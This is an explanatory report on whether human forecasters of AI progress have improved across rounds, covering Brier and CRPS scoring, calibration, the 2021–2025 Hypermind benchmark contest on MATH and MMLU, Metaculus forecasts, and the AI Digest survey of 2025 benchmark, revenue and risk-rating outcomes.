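# Have forecasters of AI progress improved over successive rounds?

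## What counts as improvement in forecasting AI

Forecasting AI progress means predicting how capable AI systems will be by a given date, or when they will reach a given milestone. A forecaster might predict the best system's score on a test by next June, or the year an AI will first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Since 2016, AI researchers, professional forecasters and interested amateurs have recorded such forecasts in surveys, prize contests, expert panels and prediction platforms (websites that collect forecasts from the public). As of December 2026, many of the forecast dates have passed. AI systems now make forecasts too, and Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten of them came within a fraction of a point per question of ten professionals in a summer 2026 tournament. This report covers only human forecasters.

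The early record was poor. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest to predict scores on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems. Forecasters expected the best score on the mathematics benchmark to be 12.7% by June 2022, but it was 50.3%. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) hoped that a year of practice would mean fewer surprises the next time. This was reasonable, because people who get regular feedback on a narrow task ought to get better at it, and new outcomes have arrived every year since.

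Reviews conflict on whether forecasters of AI progress have improved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey of 421 people whose median forecast for one very hard mathematics test came within a point of the result. Yet Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months and found that nearly every group had again expected too little progress. The conflict is partly about facts and partly about the word "improved", which people use to mean several different things.

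### What the forecasts are about

A few measures recur. MATH is a set of free-response problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from exams at high-school to postgraduate level. FrontierMath contains far harder mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score on it was 2% when the 2025 survey opened and, according to Todd, 94% by September 2026. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, taken from Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and checked for errors by human annotators.

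The time horizon works differently because it is a length of time and has no ceiling. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculates it. METR records how long human experts take on tasks that range from a few seconds to several hours or more, then estimates how an AI system's chance of success depends on that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the estimated chance of success is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it is 80%. METR's February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, so grading a forecast of one against a measurement of the other would give a meaningless result.

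### Recording and scoring a forecast

If a question has a yes-or-no answer, the forecaster gives a probability. If the answer is a number or a date, the forecaster gives a distribution, which divides 100% of the probability among the possible answers. The question is resolved, or settled, once the outcome is known. Two people forecasting "the MATH score" could face different right answers if their questions had different rules. After the second year of the contest, a reader of Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*, pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH with a tool for running code, while Steinhardt had counted 69.6% as the June record. A reply explained that the question assumed no calculator, since a short script can try a thousand candidate answers and find the one that fits. The matching question on Metaculus, a large prediction platform, may not have had that restriction.

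The usual score for a probability is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI will win Olympiad gold by some date, and another gives 60%. If the AI wins by then, the first scores 0.64 (0.8 squared) and the second scores 0.16 (0.4 squared). If it does not, they score 0.04 and 0.36, and the ranking flips. For this reason, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns against reading much into the score on a single question.

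Why square the difference? A simpler rule would pay forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened. The Metaculus FAQ shows with a fair die why that fails. The chance of a six is about 17%, but a forecaster who says 17% earns 0.72 on average under the simple rule, and one who says 5% earns 0.80. The rule pays people to exaggerate. Under the Brier score it never pays. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected score is

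q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses is proper too, and harsher on false certainty: a move from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and costs 2.3 if it does not.

The last term of the equation, q(1 − q), matters a good deal when comparing one year with another, because it depends on the question and no honesty or skill can remove it from the score. It is 0.25 for an event with a true chance of 50% and 0.09 for one with a true chance of 10%. A forecasting round (one occasion on which a group records forecasts) that consists mostly of unlikely events will therefore produce low Brier scores for almost any competent forecaster. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) state in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores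 can be compared directly only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Successive rounds of AI forecasting almost never meet this condition.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts that are distributions. Such a forecast implies a probability that the result will fall at or below each possible threshold, and the CRPS is the sum of the Brier scores of these probabilities. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

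A narrower spread improves a forecast's score when the result is close to the forecast's centre and worsens it when the result is far away. Suppose two forecasters both centre a bell curve on a benchmark score of 60%, one with a standard deviation of 2 points and the other with 10. If the result is 61%, the narrow forecast scores better, at about 0.7 against 2.4. If the result is 70%, the wide forecast scores better, at 6.0 against 8.9, which is a larger margin.

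### Calibration, intervals and percentiles

A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. When forecasts are probability distributions, calibration depends on where the outcomes fall within them. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered personal forecasts for the following June. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, which means Steinhardt had put 41% of the probability on lower scores and 59% on higher ones, and had slightly overestimated progress. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile, a slight underestimate. Neither result is remarkable, but one at the 99th percentile would be, because the forecaster had left only a 1% chance for anything that high.

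A single such outcome proves little, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see one per hundred questions on average. Several among a few questions would be strong evidence of poor calibration. Over many independent questions, outcomes should spread evenly across the forecast percentiles, with a tenth below the 10th, a tenth above the 90th, and so on. Steinhardt had only two questions, enough to rule out gross error but little else.

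On questions about dates, forecasters have underestimated progress when the outcome falls at the early end of their distribution, rather than the high end as with benchmark scores. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. Three years earlier, superforecasters (generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They underestimated progress as clearly as if a benchmark score had landed at the 98th percentile of their forecast.

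Interval coverage is a coarser version of the same check. Nine in ten of a forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the outcome. People tend to set them too narrow, which can happen even when their median is fine. In 2022, Steinhardt and a group of AI experts gave almost the same median forecast for the 2024 MATH score, 80.7% and 80% respectively. Their 95th percentiles were 97.5% and 95%. A year later, after seeing another year of results, the Metaculus crowd put the chance of the score exceeding Steinhardt's 95th percentile at 7% and the experts' at 15%. For a well-placed 95th percentile, that chance would have been 5%. Steinhardt attributed the difference mainly to practice in calibration rather than knowledge of AI.

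Forecasters can also raise coverage just by widening their intervals. An interval from 0% to 100% contains every possible benchmark score but gives no information about which scores are likely. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the goal as the sharpest, or most concentrated, distribution that is still calibrated. Forecasters who double the width of their intervals after a shock have learned something about their own ignorance, but may not have learned anything about AI.

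### Changing a forecast, losing a bias, gaining accuracy

A changed forecast is better only if it is more accurate, though discussions of AI forecasting often treat any change as an improvement. Suppose someone raises the probability of an event from 10% to 40%. If the event happens, the Brier score falls from 0.81 to 0.36, so the update was an improvement. If it does not, the score rises from 0.01 to 0.16, so the update made the forecast worse. Nobody can tell whether the forecast improved until the question resolves, and even then a single resolution is weak evidence.

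Many changes in AI forecasts still can't be scored for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards rank at 7 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average superforecaster's expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the average expert's from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between the groups narrowed, but that doesn't show that the superforecasters became more accurate, because the experts may be wrong and neither group's forecast can be checked before 2040. For much the same reason, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues for frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, since forecasters need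 a record on questions that have resolved before anyone can decide whose longer-range forecasts deserve more weight.

Bias, the average signed error, needs to be treated separately from accuracy because errors of opposite sign cancel. Throughout, a negative error means forecasters underestimated progress, and a positive error means they overestimated it. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88% and the result was 80.9%, an error of about +7 points. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%, an error of −20 points. The average signed error across the two is about −6.5 points, and the average miss is about 13.5 points. If the first error had been +20 points, the bias would have been zero, but the forecasts would have been less accurate. A group can also become much more accurate and still be biased, for example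 if its forecasts go from 40 points too low to 10 points too low.

Earlier studies of Metaculus measured the accuracy of its AI forecasts. An analysis of Metaculus forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, instead tested whether they tended to err in one direction.

Greater accuracy means a better score, but the questions change from round to round, so the comparison has to allow for their difficulty. Weather forecasters use a skill score, which compares a forecaster with a simple reference method on the same questions. With Brier scores, it is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average to the reference's. A forecaster who averages 0.16 where the reference averages 0.25 has a skill of 0.36. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who only matches the reference has 0. For AI, the obvious references are a forecast that nothing will change and a forecast that the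 current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute used both to judge its 2022 tournament. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. This matters less for judging old forecasts than for awarding prizes, because the people who made those forecasts were not trying to maximize a skill score.

### Three answers and the errors they predict

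With these distinctions in place, the question has three possible answers. Forecasters may have corrected their early underestimation. They may have overcorrected, so that they now expect too much. Or there may be no measurable change. Each predicts a different run of signed errors, here with made-up figures in percentage points:

| Answer | Early round | Middle round | Late round | Where late outcomes fall in the forecasts |
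|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | −30 | −10 | +2 | Spread evenly |
| Overcorrected | −30 | −5 | +15 | Mostly in the lower half |
| No measurable change | −30 | −25 | −32 | Mostly near the top |

Correction is the hardest of these to establish because it requires small errors, with some forecasts too high and others too low. An average error near zero in one round could come from luck, easier questions, a shorter time between forecast and outcome, or a different set of participants, even if nobody had learned anything.

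Overcorrection is also easy to confuse with guessing too high. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024), a paper in economic theory, defines overreaction by comparing where a person's belief ends up with where the evidence should have taken it. Someone who starts at 10%, sees evidence that warrants 40%, and stops at 20% has underreacted, having covered only a third of the distance. Someone who goes on to 60% has overreacted. Because the standard is the evidence rather than the outcome, a forecaster can respond to the shock of 2022 exactly as much as it warranted and still overestimate the next year's progress because a laboratory delayed a release. A single overestimate therefore does not count as overcorrection, but a run of them after a large upward revision probably does.

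When data are plentiful, economists can test whether forecasters revise by the right amount. They compare each forecaster's revision with the error that follows, measured as outcome minus forecast. If upward revisions tend to precede outcomes above the revised forecast, forecasters are revising too little; if the outcomes tend to fall below it, they are revising too much. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) applied this test to forecasts of company sales and found that forecasters revised too little when their revisions were small or moderate, and too much when they were very large. If people forecast AI the way they forecast sales, one would expect them to revise too much after a surprise as big as that of 2022. That is a guess from another field, and the test needs thousands of revisions, far more than contests with a handful of questions a year can supply. Assessments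 of AI forecasts therefore have to rely mainly on whether outcomes were above or below the forecasts.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that forecasters kept underestimating progress after the first surprises, and cites the contest's second year. That year, the professionals in the original contest again missed badly on MMLU, but Steinhardt's own forecasts landed at the 41st and 66th percentiles, and the Metaculus crowd did about as well. Whether the year shows improvement therefore depends on whose forecasts one looks at, and there is no reason why every group should have learned at the same rate. Todd also reports that one person's forecasts were too slow in early 2025 but more accurate after Todd had identified two mistakes by the end of that year.

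A finding of "no measurable change" can also have two causes, which support different conclusions. Forecasters may keep missing by the same amount in the same direction, which is evidence that they have not learned. Or the resolved questions may be too few and too different from one another to show a real improvement.

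## The four-year benchmark contest that began in 2021

In Steinhardt's contest, people forecast scores on the same four benchmarks for 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, which makes its rounds easier to compare than most. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short videos. The fourth, CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, measures how well a system classifies small pictures altered to fool it.

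Open Philanthropy paid for the contest, and Hypermind, a company whose forecasters earn money for accurate predictions, ran it. The first round was open from August to the end of September 2021. Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60 to 70, although a leaderboard for 2022 ranked 146. Participants also answered two questions about how much computing power countries and organisations would use, which Steinhardt left out when grading the results. Each of the six topics had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or an average of about $20 per participant for each date. Prizes were larger for later dates, and those for the first date totalled $3,000 across all topics, or under $8 per participant for each topic.

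### The first year

When the contest opened, the best MATH score was 6.9% and the best MMLU score was about 50%. Negative errors are again underestimates.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 |

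The forecasts were about 12 points too low on average, mostly because of MATH. Without it, they were 3 points too low. Forecasters overestimated progress only on CIFAR-10, which tested resistance to tampering. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because such resistance is a safety property, and it was lagging while general capabilities advanced quickly.

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. A well-calibrated crowd would miss on two or more of four independent questions about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU were not really independent, since both depend on progress in language models, so the two misses are somewhat weaker evidence of poor calibration than they would be on independent questions.

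For later years, the crowd had forecast MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. AI systems had come within two points of the 2025 forecast three years early. Machine learning researchers had probably expected even less, though hardly any had written their expectations down. Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, had called the 52% forecast a big update and doubted that his own estimate would have been as high as 50%. At least one person had told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because its problems were far too hard for AI.

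Google announced the 50.3% score on MATH on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the crowd would have overestimated progress by about 6 points. The forecasters still underestimated the pace of progress, because 50.3% was also far above what they expected for 2023 and 2024. But the timing is a good reason not to read too much into the exact size of any one year's error.

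### How Minerva reached 50.3%

The record belonged to Minerva, a Google language model. Steinhardt described its design in a July 2022 post, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. Google started with PaLM, its general-purpose language model, and trained it further on mathematical and technical writing. The extra text was only about 5% as large as PaLM's original training data, but Google took care to keep the equations, which had often been removed from earlier collections of web text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

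In the last step, Minerva solved each problem many times, and Google used the most common final answer. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and few ways to get it right, so wrong answers vary more than right ones. Voting added almost 17 points, whereas going from 62 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training) to 540 billion, the largest version, added 7.

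Forecasters in 2021 perhaps could not have foreseen the recipe, but they could have given a higher probability to something like it. The only MATH results at the time came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, without chain-of-thought prompting or voting. One reader of Steinhardt's first review, who admitted to having the benefit of hindsight, argued that after so few attempts even a score of 80% deserved more than a 5% chance. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

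### Whether the contest's design caused the misses

Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which made their intervals too narrow whatever they believed. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record on other platforms, complained about this when entering the contest. Lifland later estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside the 90% interval Lifland would have entered without the limit, and a 90% chance that the MATH result would still have been above the 95th percentile. The limit may therefore explain the smaller miss, on MMLU, but probably not the larger one, on MATH. It also doesn't adequately explain why the medians were so low.

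The contest's small prizes may have contributed to its forecasters' errors, but better pay and better software were not enough to prevent an underestimate in a separate forecast. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score for 2026. They used software that let them enter any distribution. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

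Steinhardt's view of the Hypermind forecasters was less settled. The first review defended them because they had at least done better than Steinhardt. Elsewhere, Steinhardt wrote that in retrospect they either had not seemed especially good at AI questions or had not tried hard enough.

### The second year

Everyone who forecast the June 2023 scores in summer 2022 knew how badly the first round had gone. Steinhardt had urged researchers to register their own predictions, and he registered his on 17 July after an hour's discussion with the research group. Metaculus had opened matching questions, and Hypermind's forecasts closed on 14 August. Metaculus copied the rules for its question *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* from Hypermind. The highest published score would count, even if the model was not public, unless it had been trained specifically on MMLU data.

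The table compares the medians from July 2022 with two forecasts. One assumes no change, and the other assumes that the monthly gains Steinhardt had estimated from past results would continue.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Recent trend continues | 85.1% | 81.9% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | about 82% |
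| **Result** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

OpenAI's GPT-4 set both records, with further training on mathematics for the MATH record. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, where the result fell within their range, but the MMLU result fell far outside their range for the second year running.

On MATH, the forecasters foresaw about 13% of the coming year's gain in the first round and 72% in the second. On MMLU, they foresaw about 41% in the first round and only 26% in the second. If they had drawn a general lesson about underestimating AI, their forecasts should have improved on both benchmarks, but they seem instead to have corrected the MATH forecast, which had embarrassed them most.

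Steinhardt had also warned in July that the forecast of 72.5% looked too low, because a model that combined the strengths of existing models would beat it. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the MMLU record, but Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Those subjects make up 19 of MMLU's 57, so combining the two models' strengths would add 6.7 points and bring the score to 74.2%. Hypermind's forecasters had four more weeks to act on this warning. By October, Google's Flan-PaLM had reached 75.2%.

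Extending the trend would have missed the MMLU result by 4.5 points, about as close as Steinhardt came and much closer than Hypermind. On MATH, the same method would have overshot by 15.5 points, and all the human forecasts were closer. Judging that progress would slow down after one huge jump therefore made those forecasts more accurate.

Hypermind's forecasters predicted the June 2023 MATH score in both rounds, so their forecasts can be compared directly. In 2021 they predicted 21%, an error of −48.6 points, and in 2022 they predicted 64.1%, an error of −5.5. Much of this improvement required only knowing Minerva's result. Minerva had already scored 50.3%, so no sensible forecast of the record could be lower, and simply repeating that number would have cut the error to −19.3. The other 14 or so of the 43 points of improvement came from the forecasters' own judgement about the year ahead.

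In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, a contest participant suggested some more mundane explanations for Hypermind's poor results. Hypermind displayed the current best score, which may have led poorly informed forecasters to guess too close to it. Some people may also have entered a forecast in 2021 and never updated it. Neither explanation has been tested. Forecasts were too low on both benchmarks, which is consistent with anchoring on the current score but also with ordinary underestimation. The median MATH forecast rose from 21% to 64.1%, which could hardly have happened if most people had left their forecasts unchanged. Outdated forecasts could have reduced accuracy more on MMLU, where old and new forecasts were probably closer together.

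The same participant had chosen not to forecast on the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did, so the crowd's forecast lacked input from at least one person who could have corrected it.

### Steinhardt's forecast and the reasoning behind it

Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd did best, with Metaculus slightly ahead. Their results are closer to one success than two, because the forecasts weren't fully independent. Steinhardt raised his median for MATH from 71% to 73% after looking at Metaculus, where the median was 74%.

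This comparison should also use the forecasts from July 2022, because anyone who forecast after OpenAI published GPT-4's score in March 2023 could look it up. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* displays a median of 86.6% beside the result of 86.4%, but that close match is weak evidence of foresight.

Steinhardt had based the MATH forecast on several considerations. MATH scores had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, but progress on other benchmarks usually slowed after an early leap, so Steinhardt assumed 60% of the old pace, which gave a score of 71%. A list of possible improvements to Minerva also gave 71%. Steinhardt saw a reason to go lower in the chance, perhaps 12%, that nobody would make significant progress during the year, but also noted that past forecasts had been too low, which was a reason to go higher. The final distribution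 had its 10th percentile at 55% and its 90th at 90%.

Because Steinhardt had published the reasoning, it was possible to check afterwards whether the forecast had come out right for the right reasons. The list of improvements had included these:

- a better way than voting to choose among the model's answers (8 points, perhaps as many as 25)
- further training on more mathematical text (about 5)
- better chain-of-thought prompting (3 to 5, perhaps 10)
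- a model of PaLM's kind with a better balance between size and training data (4, if anyone built it)
- a larger model (a couple of points)

A year later Steinhardt broke down the actual gain by cause, which the review put at 18 points in total. About 4 points came from a better balance of size and data, 5 from a bigger model and 2 from more training data overall. The largest part, about 8 points, came from training GPT-4 on its own correct solutions, written out step by step. OpenAI had done this only to make the solutions easier to read, but similar training had raised another model's score on simpler mathematics problems from 74% to 82%. Steinhardt subtracted a point because GPT-4 had received much less specialised mathematical training than Minerva, 1.5 billion tokens (pieces of text) against 26 billion.

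These figures are guesses, as Steinhardt said, but the comparison is still useful. Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models usually get more data too, and that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some ways. Steinhardt's estimate of the improvement from step-by-step training was about right, but it had assumed better prompts rather than better training.

OpenAI achieved the top item on the list, a better way than voting to choose among answers, and it added about 10 points. Steinhardt could not count those points because OpenAI had trained on data that the contest's rules did not allow. With them, the record would have been close to 80%, near the 70th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast instead of the 41st. That is still well within Steinhardt's range, but a slight overestimate would have become an underestimate. Hypermind's miss on MATH would have grown from about 5 points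 to about 15, making its apparent progress there much less impressive.

The reasoning about MMLU was more accurate. Steinhardt had predicted that the gains would come from general improvements in language models, especially from making them larger, and they did. GPT-4 set the record after seeing five example questions, with no special training for the test. Steinhardt had also expected better chain-of-thought prompting to help, but OpenAI did not use it for this result.

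It is unclear how far these results generalise. Steinhardt wrote the questions, made a forecast, judged the outcomes and assessed the reasoning, and had admitted beforehand that forecasting and judging the same question was "perhaps a bit sketchy". This probably made no difference, because the outcomes of 69.6% and 86.4% were clear. Selection is a bigger problem. Steinhardt's low opinion of experts in 2022 was based on hallway conversations, while the good forecasts of 2023 came from people who had chosen to sit down and register numbers, and people who volunteer a forecast may already know more than those who don't. Steinhardt thought that effort explained some of the difference too, and became more hopeful that experts could forecast well with a little training and a reason to be accurate. Steinhardt also ranked the AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament above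 its superforecasters on the same benchmarks, but *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups performed equally well overall across 38 questions.

### June 2024 and June 2025

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of Hypermind's forecasts for the last two dates. Metaculus was also slow to resolve its matching questions. *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed in June 2025 and was due for resolution that August, but it was still unresolved in October, and the MMLU question was still unresolved in November.

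Some of the forecasts can still be graded using other results, because a record never falls. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a Metaculus question about the best score by 1 January 2025, resolved at 94.8%. This result is a suitable comparison because the rule against calculators was first spelled out in the comments on that question. If the 94.8% also met the contest's rule about training data, the record in June 2025 was at least that high. In that case, Hypermind's 2021 forecast of 52% was at least 43 points too low, and the Metaculus crowd's July 2022 forecast of 88% was at least 7 points too low.

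By then the best scores were close to the maximum. Vals AI's *MATH 500*, which tracks scores on a 500-problem version of the test, lists a best score of 96.4% in January 2026. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models because its scores no longer distinguish between them.

The forecasts for June 2024 are harder to grade because the record without calculators is known only to lie between 69.6% and 94.8%. Hypermind's 2021 forecast of 31% was therefore at least 38 points too low, but Metaculus' 2022 forecast of 83% could have been too high or too low. If the rules had allowed calculators, the Metaculus forecast would have been too low, since GPT-4 with a tool for running code had already passed 83% in 2023. The rule against calculators, which many forecasters may never have read, could therefore decide whether they count as having underestimated progress.

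The Metaculus crowd had forecast MMLU scores of 88% for June 2024 and 93% for June 2025. GPT-4 had already scored 86.4% before the first date, and leading models were scoring above 90% by early 2025. Any overestimate was therefore at most about 2 points for 2024 and 3 points for 2025.

Whatever the exact records were, none of these four Metaculus forecasts from 2022 can have missed by more than about 14 points, while Hypermind's 2021 forecasts for MATH missed by at least 38 points. The forecasts came from different crowds, though, and the Metaculus forecasters had already seen Minerva.

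## Year-ahead surveys for 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, AI systems scored close to the maximum on MATH and MMLU, yet many people in the field were asking whether progress had stalled. On 30 November 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, opened a survey asking people to forecast results on harder tests and some measures of AI's effects on the world by the end of 2025. The survey closed on 20 January 2025 with 421 respondents, who could skip any question (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

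The respondents were an unusual group, most of whom had heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI reported that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The survey therefore tested whether people who already expected fast progress would still underestimate it.

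| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench score | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |
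| OpenAI rates a model Medium risk on cybersecurity | Low | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model Medium risk on autonomy | Low | 65% | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model High risk on weapons of mass destruction | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model High risk on persuasion | Medium | 40% | Void |

RE-Bench is a set of seven machine learning problems on which the supplied starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. OSWorld is a set of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

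On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was about 6.5 points too low on average, and the average error in either direction was about 10 points. Respondents predicted 57% of the year's gain on Cybench and 74% on OSWorld, but they overestimated the gain on SWE-bench Verified. The errors went in both directions, but four questions are too few to rule out a bias.

Two of the results are also less certain than they look. The RE-Bench score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, either of which might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the 24.5% and 72.6% scores come from partly different tests.

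### How o3 changed the FrontierMath forecasts

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened, and the best reported FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. The overall median forecast of 40% had an error of 0.7 points, which makes it look like the best in the survey, but it combines forecasts from people who had seen this jump with forecasts from people who had not.

Epoch AI found that the median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points below the eventual result, or near 10%, a figure o3 passed before the end of 2024. The median after the announcement was about 10 points above the result, or near 50%. The combined median was accurate because these errors were in opposite directions and roughly a third of the participants happened to answer before the announcement. If the survey had closed in mid-December, its FrontierMath forecast would have been its least accurate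 for any benchmark.

Epoch AI suggested that respondents had updated slightly too far after o3. Much of the overshoot may instead have come from starting at 24%, which was OpenAI's own score for o3. The organisers resolved the question using Epoch AI's evaluations, which often give lower scores, and the best score Epoch AI measured for o3 was about 18.7%. If respondents reached their forecast by adding about 27 points of expected progress to 24%, adding the same amount to 18.7% would have given about 46%, an error of 5 points instead of 10.

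The organisers also found higher forecasts after the announcement on other questions, but they published those comparisons as charts without the medians.

### Why the other benchmark forecasts missed

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Some argued that the tasks were hard, without extending the trend in past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny that would follow. They were wrong, since Anthropic published the final score of 82% for Claude Opus 4.5.

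The starting value mattered here too. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was clearly too high. Respondents had argued that coding suited the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that companies were training models specifically to do well on this test. Some also reasoned that benchmark scores usually rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range, and that SWE-bench Verified was already at 72%.

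That last figure was o3's. Binksmith and colleagues rejected it because, by their account, OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts at each problem, while the question allowed only one. The record under the survey's rules was 62% in December 2024, so the actual gain over 2025 was about 19 points. A respondent who started from 72% and forecast 88% expected a gain of 16 points, slightly less than the actual gain. But others started from 55%, because the organisers updated the reference figures several weeks after opening the survey, so the o3 figure cannot be the whole explanation.

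Epoch AI was puzzled that the scores stopped near 81%, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, and 87% of all the problems had been solved by at least one model it had run. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader cited later findings from OpenAI and METR. OpenAI concluded that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Rejecting correct solutions lowers scores, which may be why they didn't reach 88% in 2025, while having seen the problems in training raises them. METR found that the software's maintainers would turn down about half of the solutions that pass. This is a good reason to doubt that the score measures useful work, but it doesn't excuse the forecast, because the question was only about the score.

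### Risk levels

OpenAI used to rate its models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise. They favored the correct outcome on cybersecurity and autonomy, but not on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where they put the chance of a High rating at 30%.

A model could earn that rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known one. Many respondents argued that the first was too hard for AI, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they paid too little attention to the second, which GPT-5.2 appears to have done.

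The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26 across all three resolved questions, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Without the weapons question, the score falls to 0.14. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues announced the next month that they would treat the weapons question as ambiguous, but Epoch AI's later table lists it as a Yes.

### The revenue miss

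Respondents were furthest off on revenue. The three companies' combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) reached almost twice the median forecast.

Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations for signs that people had misread the question and forecast total revenue for the year, which is lower than annualised revenue when a company is growing. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and the other 22 were too vague to tell. Eli Lifland, who helped run the survey, noted that such confusion would hardly have mattered. The starting figure was annualised, so anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate would have got an annualised answer.

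The starting figure was a bigger problem. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4bn rather than $4.7bn. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from the correct figure gives $21.8bn, which removes about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold.

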